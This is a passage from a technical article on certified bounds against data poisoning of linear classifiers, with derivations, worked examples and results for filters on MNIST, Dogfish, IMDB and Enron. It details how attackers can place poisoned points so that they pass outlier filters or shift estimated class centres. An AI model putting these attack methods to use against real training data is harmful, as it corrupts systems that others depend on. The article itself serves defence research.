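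$$\mathbf{M}=\max_{\mathcal{D}_p\subseteq\mathcal{F}}\ \min_{\|\theta\|_2\le\rho}\ \frac1n L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c\cup\mathcal{D}_p).$$

The minimax loss $\mathbf{M}$ is the highest training loss that an attacker can force when the defender responds with the best model for the combined data. Dividing the total loss by $n$, the number of clean points, gives each poisoned point the same weight as a clean one. As Koh and colleagues note, $\mathbf{M}$ is therefore $1+\epsilon$ times the average loss over the combined data.

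The two approximations make $\mathbf{M}$ only an approximate upper bound on the worst-case test loss. The peer reviewers of Steinhardt and colleagues' paper broadly accepted that a tractable analysis required this. One asked for a more precise account of the approximations, and another warned that readers might misinterpret the word "certificate", which has a strict meaning in complexity theory.

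### Letting the attacker move second

Computing $\mathbf{M}$ directly would mean searching over all sets of $\epsilon n$ feasible points and retraining the model for each. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid this by swapping the minimum and the maximum:

$$\mathbf{M}\ \le\ \min_{\theta}\ \max_{\mathcal{D}_p\subseteq\mathcal{F}}\ \frac1n L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c\cup\mathcal{D}_p).$$

To see why this holds, take any model $\theta_0$ and any poisoned set $\mathcal{D}_0$. The best model for $\mathcal{D}_0$ has a loss no higher than that of $\theta_0$ on the same data. The loss of $\theta_0$ on $\mathcal{D}_0$ is no higher than the largest loss any poisoned set can inflict on $\theta_0$. This is true for every pair, including the poisoned set whose best model has the highest loss and the model whose largest possible loss is lowest. In the game, the attacker now sees the finished model before choosing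 the poison, which can only help the attacker.

The swap makes the attacker's problem much simpler. With $\theta$ fixed, the poison contributes a plain sum of $\epsilon n$ losses. The points no longer affect one another, because the defender does not retrain and the feasible set does not move. The attacker can therefore maximise each term separately, and the same point is the best choice every time. Let $\ell_{\max}(\theta)$ be the loss at that point, the largest of any feasible point. Putting all $\epsilon n$ copies there contributes $\epsilon\,\ell_{\max}(\theta)$, so the whole expression becomes

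$$U(\theta)=\frac1n L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c)+\epsilon\,\ell_{\max}(\theta),\qquad \mathbf{M}\le\min_\theta U(\theta).$$

In words, $U(\theta)$ is the average clean loss plus $\epsilon$ times the loss of the worst point that the filter would let through.

The inequality $\mathbf{M}\le U(\theta)$ holds for every allowed $\theta$, including models that the defender would never learn. A search for the $\theta$ that minimizes $U$ can therefore stop early and still give a valid upper bound on $\mathbf{M}$, though a higher one than necessary. The search is also easy in principle, because $U$ is convex. The loss is convex in $\theta$ and a maximum of convex functions is convex, so this holds for any feasible set $\mathcal{F}$, even one made of isolated points.

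The inner maximum is less forgiving. If a solver returns a feasible point that is bad but not the worst, the computed value of $U(\theta)$ is too low and may not be a bound at all. With the hinge loss, finding the worst point means minimising $y\langle\theta,x\rangle$ over the feasible inputs for each label and keeping the worse of the two results. For the L2 filter alone, there is a formula. If the filter accepts points within distance $r_y$ of the class centre $\mu_y$, the worst point lies on the edge of the sphere, directly towards the wrong side of the decision boundary, and its loss is

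$$\max\big(0,\ 1-y\langle\theta,\mu_y\rangle+r_y\|\theta\|_2\big).$$

A wider sphere or a longer $\theta$ lets the attacker cause a larger loss. This formula no longer applies when the slab filter is added, but finding the largest loss is still a small convex problem for each label.

### An example in one dimension

Suppose half the clean points are at $x=2$ with label $+1$ and the other half at $x=-2$ with label $-1$. The model is a single number $\theta$. Every clean point has margin $2\theta$, so the average clean loss is $\max(0,1-2\theta)$, which is zero when $\theta \ge 0.5$.

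The filter accepts a point labelled $+1$ only if $x\ge-1$, and a point labelled $-1$ only if $x\le1$. For positive $\theta$, the worst feasible point is $x=-1$ with label $+1$, or its mirror image. Its margin is $-\theta$ and its loss is $1+\theta$, so

$$U(\theta)=\max(0,\,1-2\theta)+\epsilon(1+\theta).$$

At $\epsilon=0.1$, increasing $\theta$ lowers $U$ until the clean loss reaches zero at $\theta=0.5$. Beyond that, only the poison term changes, and it rises, so the minimum is $U(0.5)=0+0.1\times1.5=0.15$.

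The true worst case is zero clean loss, since the defender learns a model that achieves this whatever feasible poison the attacker adds at this budget. For instance, if all the poison sits at $x=-1$ with label $+1$, the defender learns $\theta=0.5$ and classifies every clean point correctly. The entire 0.15 is loss on the poison, which we included when we added the poisoned points to the sum.

A wider filter might allow a point labelled $+1$ to lie as low as $x=-10$, again with the mirror image for the other label. The worst loss then becomes $1+10\theta$. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the best $\theta$ is still 0.5, but the bound rises to $0.1\times6=0.6$. The clean loss is still zero under any attack, so the bound has become looser.

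At $\epsilon=0.25$, a small increase in $\theta$ lowers the clean loss by 2 per unit of $\theta$ but raises the poison term by $0.25\times10=2.5$ per unit. The best $\theta$ therefore falls to 0, where the model gives every input a score of zero, and the bound is $1+0.25=1.25$.

| Lowest $x$ allowed for label $+1$ | $\epsilon$ | Best $\theta$ | Bound | Highest clean loss an attack can cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
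| −1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| −10 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The last row shows that the bound can also be exact. If the attacker puts all the poison at $x=-10$ with label $+1$, the defender minimises $\max(0,1-2\theta)+0.25\max(0,1+10\theta)$ and learns $\theta=-0.1$. This model fits the poison perfectly and misclassifies every clean point, with a clean loss of 1.2. Moving the poison to just below $x=-8$ can raise the clean loss arbitrarily close to 1.25. The point with the largest loss under a fixed model is therefore not always the best place for poison when the defender can retrain.

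With the wide filter, when $\epsilon$ is below 0.2, the defender gets a lower loss by fitting the clean data and misclassifying the poison. Above 0.2, an attacker can make the loss lower for a defender that fits the poison and misclassifies the clean data. The bound is loose below this threshold and nearly exact above it. With the narrow filter, the threshold is $\epsilon=2$, or two poisoned points for every clean one.

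### Computing the bound and an attack together

Steinhardt and colleagues minimise $U$ with an online-learning algorithm, a method that updates a model after each new example. Besides the bound, it produces a candidate attack. The inputs are the clean data, the feasible set, the budget, the radius $\rho$ and a step size $\eta$. The algorithm starts at $\theta_1=0$ and repeats the following steps for $t=1,\dots,\epsilon n$:

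1. Find the feasible point $(x_t,y_t)$ with the largest loss under the current model $\theta_t$.
2. Compute $U(\theta_t)$ from this point, and let $U^*$ be the lowest value found so far.
3. Compute the gradient $g_t$ of the average clean loss plus $\epsilon$ times the loss at $(x_t,y_t)$.
4. Set $\theta_{t+1}=-s_t(g_1+\dots+g_t)$. The multiplier $s_t$ equals $\eta$ at first and shrinks when necessary to keep $\|\theta_{t+1}\|_2\le\rho$.

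The calculation outputs the upper bound $U^*$ and a list of the $\epsilon n$ worst points, which is the full number of poisoned points the budget allows. It needs the clean data, which a defender under attack does not have, so Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a way to assess a defence at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean, and not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

In the one-dimensional example with the narrow filter, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the first model is $\theta=0$ and $U=1.1$. All feasible points have the same loss under this model, so suppose the algorithm picks $x=-1$ with label $+1$. The gradient is $-2+0.1=-1.9$, and the next model is $\theta=0.19$, with $U=0.739$. Two more rounds give $\theta=0.38$ with $U=0.378$ and $\theta=0.57$ with $U=0.157$. The clean loss is now zero, so the gradient is $0.1$, and $\theta$ falls by 0.01 per round until it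 reaches 0.5, where $U=0.15$.

To measure how good the result is, we need the notion of regret. Suppose that a learner faces a new loss function $f_t$ in each of $T$ rounds and chooses its model $\theta_t$ before seeing $f_t$. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen with hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\theta_t)-\min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\theta).$$

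Here $f_t(\theta)$ is the average clean loss plus $\epsilon\,\ell(\theta;x_t,y_t)$. Let $A$ be the training loss that the candidate attack $\mathcal{D}_p$ forces, $A=\min_\theta\frac1n L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c\cup\mathcal{D}_p)$. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that

$$A\ \le\ \mathbf{M}\ \le\ U^*\qquad\text{and}\qquad U^*-A\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{Regret}(\epsilon n)}{\epsilon n}.$$

So the gap between the upper bound and the candidate attack is at most the average regret. The proof takes three observations.

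- The point $(x_t,y_t)$ is the worst one for $\theta_t$, so $f_t(\theta_t)=U(\theta_t)$. The learner's average loss is the average of the values $U(\theta_t)$, which is at least $U^*$.
- For any single $\theta$, the average of the functions $f_t(\theta)$ is the clean loss plus $\epsilon/T$ times the total loss on the attack points. Since $T=\epsilon n$, the factor $\epsilon/T$ equals $1/n$, and the average is exactly $\frac1n L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c\cup\mathcal{D}_p)$. Its minimum is $A$.
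- The average regret is the difference between these two averages, so it is at least $U^*-A$.

The inequality $A\le\mathbf{M}$ holds even if the points found along the way do not form an optimal attack, because $\mathbf{M}$ is the maximum over all feasible poisoned sets. One peer reviewer of Steinhardt and colleagues' paper initially thought the inequality might require an optimal attack, but later agreed that it does not.

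With a suitable step size, the average regret of this algorithm shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so ten times as many rounds cut the guaranteed gap by a factor of about three. Dogfish at $\epsilon=0.03$ allows only 54 rounds, so the guarantee is weaker there, but anyone who runs the algorithm can compute the gap $U^*-A$ directly. The later version by Koh and colleagues runs extra rounds before it begins to record attack points.

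For large datasets the gap vanishes, so letting the attacker move second adds almost nothing to the bound. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) uses the same kind of argument to prove a version of the minimax theorem, which gives conditions under which the order of the minimum and the maximum does not matter. Most of the slack must therefore come from counting the loss on the poison and any error from the two approximations.

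A small gap also doesn't show whether the candidate attack is harmful. In the first row of the example, the attack achieves $A=U^*=0.15$ but leaves every clean prediction correct. To learn an attack's practical effect, one has to train a model on the poisoned data and measure its test loss.

### Results for images

Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to an SVM protected by both the L2 and slab filters, using the true class centres. In their plot of the two filters, each threshold is at the 70th percentile of the clean data, which is much stricter than the 5% removal in later experiments by Koh and colleagues.

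On MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, the bound on the hinge loss stayed below 0.1 up to $\epsilon=0.3$. This bound also limits the error rate, which was certified to be at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. None of the attacks tested raised the test error above 4% on either dataset.

These numbers leave a fairly narrow range for the true worst case. The clean errors are 0.7% and 1.3%, so a worst case of 7% or 10% would still be much worse, but neither classifier could collapse if the approximations hold. Earlier attacks on both datasets succeeded when there was no defence, so this robustness comes from the filters.

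The candidate attack reached the upper bound on the training loss, as the theory predicts. Except at small budgets, the trained model also fitted the poison almost perfectly, so nearly all the loss fell on clean data and the bound was close to the actual damage. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that the model can easily fit any point that passes these filters without losing much accuracy on other points, and that it does so once there is enough poison for this to lower the total training loss. In the one-dimensional example, the model likewise starts to fit the poison at $\epsilon=0.2$, but doing so ruins the classifier.

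They compared the candidate attack with two simpler ones. The first copied clean points, reversed their labels, and kept only the copies that would pass the filter, but it was too weak to do much damage. The second moved the poisoned points step by step to raise the test loss, and appeared to get stuck at local optima. The candidate attack did the most damage throughout. It could have spread its points over the feasible set, but on MNIST-1-7 it placed most of them close to a single location on the boundary, all with the same label.

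### Text and whole numbers

Unlike image features, word counts in text must be whole numbers. Finding the worst feasible point therefore becomes an integer quadratic program, which can take a very long time to solve.

For the upper bound, Steinhardt and colleagues drop the whole-number constraint and allow fractional counts. This gives the attacker more points to choose from, so the maximum cannot fall and the bound remains valid. But a real document cannot contain 0.1 of a word, so an attacker could not use the points found this way. For Enron, they used a commercial solver to look for good whole-number points, with no guarantee of finding the best. IMDB was too large for the solver, so they rounded each fractional count up or down at random, with probabilities that keep its expected value the same.

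Allowing fractional word counts can make the bound much too high. Suppose 100 rare words each have weight 1 in the model, their average count is close to zero, and the L2 filter allows a squared distance of 1 along these words. An attacker limited to whole numbers can add one of the words once, which changes the score by 1. With fractions, the attacker can add 0.1 of every word. The squared distance is still $100\times0.1^2=1$, but the score changes by 10. With thousands of rare words, the difference can be even larger.

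Rounding causes the opposite problem for the attack. A count of 0.1 becomes 1 with probability 0.1, so its expected square is 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the filter may remove the rounded document. Steinhardt and colleagues compensated with a more cautious distance limit, which left the attacker with fewer options. Because the upper bound was too high and the attack too weak, the gap between them was wide on both text datasets.

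On IMDB, the attack still raised the test error from 12% to 23% with 3% poison, even though every poisoned review had to pass a filter that knew the true class centres. This is enough to show that the filter does not adequately protect the IMDB classifier. The result does not depend on the approximations behind the bound, because the error was measured on a trained model.

Koh and colleagues later found a better way to handle the rounding. For a count $x$, they replace $x^2$ in the distance with the expected square after rounding,

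$$f(x)=x\big(\lceil x\rceil+\lfloor x\rfloor\big)-\lceil x\rceil\lfloor x\rfloor,$$

where $\lceil x\rceil$ and $\lfloor x\rfloor$ are $x$ rounded up and down. This function equals $x^2$ at whole numbers and connects those values with straight lines. In the example of the 100 rare words, 0.1 of each word now uses up a squared distance of 10 instead of 1, so the filter rejects it. The largest permitted change in the score falls back to 1, the correct value.

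Koh and colleagues introduced this constraint to build stronger attacks, but it could also tighten the upper bound. The modified feasible set still contains every whole-number point that the L2 filter accepts, so a maximum over it would be a valid bound. It also excludes many fractional points that inflate the original bound. Koh and colleagues leave open whether their improvements to the attack can produce tighter bounds within the 2017 framework.

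### Bounding the clean loss directly

Counting the loss on the poison can add a lot of slack to the bound, so one might try to maximise the clean loss itself. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) try this in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, for a defender who uses no filter. The attacker chooses the features of a fixed number of added points, with each feature between 0 and 1 and the labels set in advance.

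The regularised logistic loss has a single minimum, where its gradient is zero. Costa and colleagues can therefore replace the training step with the equation that sets the gradient to zero, and search over the poison and the model together. They rewrite the problem so that the only non-convex parts are products of two variables. A solver encloses each product between linear limits, which gives an upper bound on the attacker's best result. It then splits the ranges of the variables to tighten the bound.

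They tested the method on eight datasets with at most 58 features and allowed an hour for each problem. Their reformulation gave substantially better upper bounds than a more direct one, but it was still difficult to prove that an attack was the worst possible. A faster local search found attacks that, with 5% poison, lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on a spam dataset and 1.4 points on a breast-cancer dataset. This search cannot rule out stronger attacks.

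Sosnin and colleagues met a similar limit with their exact method. On a small synthetic dataset with a linear model, their solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only if the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. With six or more, it returned a valid upper bound that was not necessarily exact. The minimax calculation can handle thousands of poisoned images with 784 features each because it computes a looser bound.

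### Attackers who adapt during training

The minimax calculation assumes that all the poison is in place before training starts. Some systems keep learning from new data, and an attacker who can watch the model change may do more damage. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) bounds this damage with a related duality argument. In its setting, each incoming example is poisoned with probability $\epsilon$, and the attacker picks the poisoned point from a fixed allowed set $\mathcal{A}$ after seeing the current model $\theta$. An update then produces the next model $\theta'$.

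For any function $V$ of the model's parameters, the attacker's long-run average loss $\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is at most

$$\max_{\theta,\ z\in\mathcal{A}}\ \Big(\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}[V(\theta')]-V(\theta)\Big),$$

where $z$ is the poisoned point and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the random choice of the incoming example. Once the process has settled into a steady state, $V(\theta')$ and $V(\theta)$ have the same average, so the two extra terms cancel and only the loss remains. As with $U(\theta)$, every choice gives a valid bound and a better choice gives a tighter one. Bose and colleagues restrict $V$ to quadratic functions, which, after some further relaxation, turns the search for a good one into a convex problem.

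They computed bounds on the hinge loss of linear classifiers for pairs of classes from three image collections, with 1% to 5% poison. They also applied the method to a linear model that scores the helpfulness of a language model's answers. In the image experiments, the losses from three kinds of attack always stayed below the bound. The allowed set in those experiments contains every input of length at most 1, so the guarantee comes from the limit on length and from regularisation, not from an outlier filter.

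## When does such a loss bound stop holding?

The certificates of 7% error on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish apply to a filter that knows the true centre of each class. A real defender has to estimate the centres from the incoming data, including any poison. Steinhardt and colleagues also analysed a filter that does this, and at $\epsilon=0.3$ found an attack that raises the error on MNIST-1-7 to 40%.

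### How poison moves the filter

Suppose a class has $n_y$ clean points with mean $\mu_y$, and the attacker adds $m$ points with mean $\bar z$. The defender's estimate of the centre is then

$$\hat\mu_y=\frac{n_y\mu_y+m\bar z}{n_y+m}.$$

To pass the L2 filter, poisoned points must lie within its radius $r$ of the new centre $\hat\mu_y$, not of the true one. If they all pass, their mean also lies within $r$ of $\hat\mu_y$, and rearranging the formula gives

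$$\hat\mu_y-\mu_y=\frac{m}{n_y}\,(\bar z-\hat\mu_y),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\hat\mu_y-\mu_y\|_2\le\frac{m}{n_y}\,r.$$

With two classes of equal size, an attacker with $\epsilon=0.03$ who puts all the poison into one class can move that class's centre by at most 6% of the radius. At $\epsilon=0.3$ the limit is 60%.

A similar limit holds for systems that update their centre continuously. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that accepts a new point if it lies within $r$ of the average of earlier points. If the detector starts with $n$ points and never forgets any, $i$ poisoned points can move the centre by at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii, so a shift of three radii takes about 19 poisoned points for every original one. If it keeps only $n$ points at a time, so that it can follow genuine changes in the data, the shift can reach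 $i/n$ radii, and three poisoned points per original one are enough. But if the attacker controls only a share $\nu$ of the incoming data, the expected shift never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, however long the attack lasts. This equals the limit $m/n_y$ above, with $\nu$ as the poisoned share of the class. (The proof assumes that the detector accepts all genuine points.)

The slab filter is more sensitive because it measures distance along the line joining the two centres, which rotates when one centre moves sideways. If the radius is large compared with the distance between the centres, even a shift of a fraction of the radius can rotate the line by a large angle.

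In the earlier two-dimensional example, the class centres were $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$. Suppose the L2 filter accepts distances up to 6 and the slab filter accepts scores up to 8. For every three clean points labelled $+1$, the attacker adds one poisoned point with the same label at $(-2,6)$, directly above the centre of the other class.

| Centres used by the filter | Centre of class $+1$ | L2 distance of the poison (limit 6) | Slab score of the poison (limit 8) |
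|---|---|---|---|
| True centres | (2, 0) | 7.2 | 16 |
| Estimated from the mixture | (1, 1.5) | 5.4 | 2.25 |

Both filters accept the poison only because they use estimated centres instead of the true ones. The attack on MNIST-1-7 works the same way. It puts nearly all the poison at a single location, well outside the region that the filter would accept if the data contained no poison.

### Why the bound loses its matching attack

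With a fixed filter, the attacker's best response to a given model is to put all the poison at one location. This is no longer true when the poison affects the filter, because some points may be useful only for moving a centre so that others can pass. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore replace $U(\theta)$ with a maximum over whole distributions of poison:

$$\tilde U(\theta)=\frac1n L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c)+\epsilon\max_{\pi:\ \mathrm{supp}(\pi)\subseteq\mathcal{F}(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

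Here $\pi$ describes how the attacker spreads the poison over locations. The condition under the maximum requires every location that holds poison to pass the filter computed with that poison. As before, the minimax loss $\mathbf{M}$ is at most $\tilde U(\theta)$ for every $\theta$, provided we can find the maximum.

However, the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to find an attack close to the bound. The proof for fixed filters combined the points from all rounds into one attack, which works because each point passes the filter regardless of the others. With estimated centres, attacks that pass separately can fail when combined. In the example, poison at $(-2,-6)$ passes for the same reason as poison at $(-2,6)$. But if the attacker puts half the poison at each location, the vertical shifts cancel and the estimated centre is $(1,0)$. Every poisoned point then has an L2 distance of 6.7 and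 a slab score of 9, and both filters reject it.

The average of two feasible attacks can therefore be infeasible, so the set of feasible attacks is not convex. Steinhardt and colleagues responded by generating a separate candidate attack in each round and keeping the most damaging one. This often worked well in their experiments, but nothing guarantees a small gap between the attack and the bound.

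### Computing the bound for a support vector machine

The maximum in $\tilde U(\theta)$ is hard to compute in general, but for a two-class SVM the attacker needs at most four poison locations, two per class. As in the two-point theorem, the attacker can replace all the poisoned points in a class whose margin is below 1 with copies of their average. This also leaves the class centre, and therefore the filter, unchanged. Points with a margin of at least 1 add no loss but can still move the centre, so the attacker replaces them separately with copies of their own average.

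The search for the worst attack on a given model $\theta$ then has three steps:

1. Choose at random how to divide the poison among the four locations.
2. Find the worst locations for this division. The loss, the L2 distances and the slab scores depend only on inner products among seven vectors: the four locations, the two clean class means and $\theta$. The unknowns therefore fit into a 7×7 matrix of inner products, and the loss and the filter constraints are linear in its entries. Such a matrix must be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Maximising a linear function under these conditions is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve.
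3. Repeat with many other divisions and keep the highest loss.

The matrix has the same size whether an image has 784 features or 2,048. The random search covers only three free numbers, since the four shares must add up to 1. It could still miss the worst division, in which case the computed value of $\tilde U(\theta)$ would be too low. The result is therefore a numerical estimate of an upper bound. The programme also omits the limits on pixel brightness, because these seven vectors' inner products cannot express them. Omitting the limits can only raise the bound, but the attacks may not consist of valid images.

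### Results with estimated centres

| Filter | Poison | MNIST-1-7 | Dogfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| True centres | 30% | Bound: error at most 7% | Bound: error at most 10% |
| Estimated centres | 5% | Bound: training loss at most 0.12 | Similar to MNIST-1-7 |
| Estimated centres | 30% | Attack: error 40% | Attack: error 22% |

Steinhardt and colleagues consider MNIST-1-7 safe with up to 5% poison. A loss of 0.12 allows an error of up to 12%, so the bound rules out a collapse but not a large increase from the clean error of 0.7%. At 30% poison, the protection is gone. The attack on Dogfish raised the hinge loss from 0.05 to 0.59 and the error from 1% to 22%, more than double the limit certified for true centres.

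Koh and colleagues later attacked MNIST-1-7 at 30% poison with their influence attack. The error rose by 1.1 percentage points when the attack treated the filter as fixed, and by 7.5 points when it recomputed the filter after each step. Both increases were far less than the 39 points that the semidefinite programme achieved. Koh and colleagues suggest that poor tuning or starting points may explain the difference, or that step-by-step methods may work badly at large budgets. Their attack also had to keep pixel brightness within limits, which may account for part of the difference.

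Recomputing the filter matters much less at small budgets. On Enron at 3% poison, it added only a few percentage points to the error. Koh and colleagues explain that the slab filter prevents only a few points of error on Enron, so an attacker cannot gain much more than that by corrupting it. A fixed filter is therefore a reasonable approximation for attackers with a few per cent of the data.

### When training loss is a poor guide to test loss

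Even with a fixed filter, the bound limits the training loss, and it applies to the test loss only if the two are close. They are least likely to be close when the number of features is near or above the number of training examples. Dogfish has 1,800 training images with 2,048 features each. With that many features, a linear model with large enough parameters can usually fit any set of labels. An attacker might then steer the defender towards a model with almost no training loss but many errors on new images, and a low bound on the training loss would not rule this out.

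Limiting the size of the parameters prevents this, but the guarantee is weak for small datasets. For Dogfish, the formula from the previous section allows a difference of about $0.083\,\rho R$ between training and test loss, with 99% confidence. If scores can reach 3, this comes to 0.25, more than twice the certified loss of 0.1. A tighter limit would reduce the allowed difference but could stop the model from fitting clean data.

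It is unclear how much attackers can exploit this in practice. Koh and colleagues note that Dogfish and Enron both have about as many features as examples, which might let attackers exploit overfitting. But their regularisation tests on Enron, described earlier, suggest their own attacks did not rely on overfitting.

### When the filter deletes useful data

The bound also assumes that the defender trains on all the clean data. Deleting a random fraction of a large dataset would usually do little harm, but an attacker can influence which points the filter deletes. In the two-dimensional example, a clean point at $(2,-5)$ with label $+1$ is 5 units from the true centre, so the L2 filter would normally keep it. After the attack, it is 6.6 units from the estimated centre, so the filter deletes it. Points like this limit how far the poison at $(-2,6)$ can tilt the decision boundary, so deleting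 them lets the poison tilt it further.

The calculation also considers only attacks in which every poisoned point passes the filter. This restriction doesn't matter if the filter is fixed, because deleted points have no effect. But if the defender computes the centres once, from all the data, points that the filter later deletes still influence the centres. An attacker could add a few very distant points to move a centre and choose the rest to pass the filter, and the bound does not cover such attacks. Limits on pixel brightness restrict them on MNIST-1-7, but Dogfish features can take any value.

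Research on other filters shows that the loss of clean data is a practical concern:

- *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) illustrates how a filter can make an attack worse. In its example, 30 poisoned points bias a model's predictions for a group of 20 genuine points. A defence called TRIM, which repeatedly deletes high-loss points and retrains, then increases the bias, because the genuine points have become the ones that the model fits badly.
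- *Witches' Brew* (2020), which introduced a targeted attack, tested an outlier filter on CIFAR-10. When the filter deleted 500 images, on average 252 were clean and 248 poisoned. Random deletion would have removed 300 clean images and 200 poisoned ones.
- *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) warns that its own filter may be more likely to delete examples from minority classes, because the model has less data to learn them from.

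### When the loss is not convex

The bound limits the training loss of the best model for the poisoned data and assumes that the defender finds this model. Standard software can find it with the hinge loss, but neural networks have non-convex losses, so their training can stop at a local minimum. Suppose the best network for a poisoned dataset has a training loss of 0.1, but the defender's training stops at one with a loss of 0.9. A bound of 0.15 on the minimax loss would still be correct, but it would not apply to the defender's network.

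An attacker could try to cause this failure deliberately, which is why Steinhardt and colleagues say that their upper bounds are not valid for non-convex losses. Koh and colleagues add that a single poisoned point might trap training at a very bad local minimum. They also consider replacing the hinge loss with a non-convex loss that has a maximum value, which would limit the loss that any one poisoned point could add. This might make the classifier more robust, but it would give attackers the same opportunity to interfere with training.

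Dogfish illustrates a partial workaround. Its features come from an existing neural network, and only the linear classifier on top is trained on the data that the attacker can poison. The bound can cover attacks on this classifier, but not on the network that produces the features. Other methods, such as the one in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), bound the training process itself and can handle neural networks.

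### Assessing a design or guaranteeing a deployed model

Like the version for fixed filters, the calculation with estimated centres requires the clean dataset $\mathcal{D}_c$, so a defender can use it to assess a defence's design but not to guarantee a deployed model's loss. Running it on the poisoned mixture would bound the effect of adding more poison to data that is already poisoned, and would measure the loss partly on the attacker's points.

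Steinhardt and colleagues suggest testing a filter on several known image datasets to gain some confidence that it will also protect an image classifier trained on other data. This reasoning depends on how similar the datasets are. The same pair of filters protects MNIST-1-7 but fails on IMDB, so a good result on one dataset may mean little for a very different one.

Bose and colleagues' bound for adaptive attackers also requires the clean distribution. They use other datasets to choose the learning rate and regularisation strength. For several pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8, they calculate the clean loss plus a multiple of the certified loss, and they pick the settings with the lowest average. They then use these settings to train a classifier for 1s and 7s, but certifying it still requires clean 1s and 7s.

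A defender could also compute the class centres from a small set of verified examples, so that poison elsewhere could not move them. According to *SAGE*, existing defences that rely on verified data assume from 100 examples to 20% of the training set, or 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. But the average of 100 examples typically misses the true centre by about a tenth of the usual distance between a point and the centre. At 3% poison, the attacker in the calculation above could move the centre by only 6% of the radius, so 100 verified examples might give a less accurate centre than the poisoned data, although random error is less harmful than a shift that an attacker has chosen. At 30% poison, the verified examples would clearly be better. Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with a very large verified set could train on that set alone.

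Little later work appears to restore the bound for filters fitted to poisoned data. The bound of Bose and colleagues does not cover these filters, because it assumes a fixed allowed set. Koh and colleagues left open whether the framework could include other filters, such as the loss filter. In *Sever* (2018), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues described the 2017 filter as "brittle in high dimensions" and designed a different one with a proved guarantee.

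## Why are some datasets much harder to poison than others?

The L2 and slab filters protect MNIST-1-7 but fail on IMDB, so the outcome depends on the data as well as the defence. To isolate the effect of the data, Suya and colleagues attacked linear SVMs that had no outlier filter. The poisoned points were limited only by each dataset's input rules, such as the range of pixel brightness. They tried four attacks (influence, KKT, min-max and a model-targeted attack explained below), each with 3% poison, and recorded the highest error.

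Poisoning raised the error by 2.4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7, by 2.7 on handwritten 6s and 9s, and by 3.2 on Adult, a collection of personal records labelled by income. It raised the error by 6.6 points on handwritten 4s and 9s, by 8 to 9 on Dogfish (the paper gives both figures) and by 31.9 on Enron. The clean error, measured without poison, did not predict these increases. Adult's clean error was 21.5%, but poisoning added only 3.2 points. When the researchers removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but poisoning still raised it by 33.1 points.

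The Dogfish figure does not show how much the error differed between training and test images. With 3% poison, the model misclassified 31.8% of the test images but only 6.5% of the clean training images. Adding just two images (0.1% poison) raised the test error from 0.8% to 9.5%. The attacker knew the test images and could tailor the poison to them, so Suya and colleagues also took the training images into account when they reported the damage. The minimax bound relies on training loss and test loss being close, but on Dogfish an attacker can evidently make them differ widely.

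The four attacks mostly did similar amounts of damage on each dataset. This could mean that the robust datasets are safe, or that all four attacks share a weakness that a better attack would avoid. Suya and colleagues analysed the best possible attack because more tests with known attacks could not settle which explanation was right.

### Defining the best possible attack

Let $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta)$ be the probability that model $\theta$ misclassifies a fresh clean example. For a given training set, an optimal attack achieves the maximum in the earlier worst-case loss formula, with $\mathrm{Risk}(\hat\theta)$ replacing the test loss. The poison must lie in the feasible set $\mathcal{F}$, and the attacker may use less than the whole budget. This maximum depends on which examples are in the training set, so a second definition replaces the clean training set and the poison set with distributions.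 The attacker chooses a distribution $\pi$ over feasible points and a weight $\delta\le\epsilon$, and the defender learns the model that minimises $\mathbf{L}(\theta)+\delta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(\theta;x,y)]$.

Suya and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the two maxima differ by at most $2\rho\sqrt{a/\kappa}$, under three conditions:

- The training set is large enough that, for every allowed model, the average loss on a sample of that size is within $a$ of the true average.
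- The loss is strongly convex with constant $\kappa$, meaning that it curves upwards at least that much in every direction. Regularisation usually ensures this.
- A small change in the parameters changes the risk by at most $\rho$ times the size of the change. This fails if many examples lie exactly on a decision boundary.

For linear models, $a$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the guaranteed difference shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, and halving it requires sixteen times as much data.

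They also prove that using the whole budget never hurts the attacker, provided that clean examples are feasible. The attacker can fill any unused budget with a scaled-down copy of the poisoned mixture, which leaves the defender's best model unchanged. The damage from an optimal attack therefore cannot fall as the budget grows. On Enron, several tested attacks did less damage at higher budgets, a sign that they were not optimal.

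### Two classes on a line

Suya and colleagues solved the problem exactly for one simple case, in which the two classes follow Gaussian distributions on a line, with means $\gamma_1<\gamma_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier predicts the sign of $wx+b$, where $w$ must be $+1$ or $-1$, and the attacker may place poisoned points anywhere between $-u$ and $u$.

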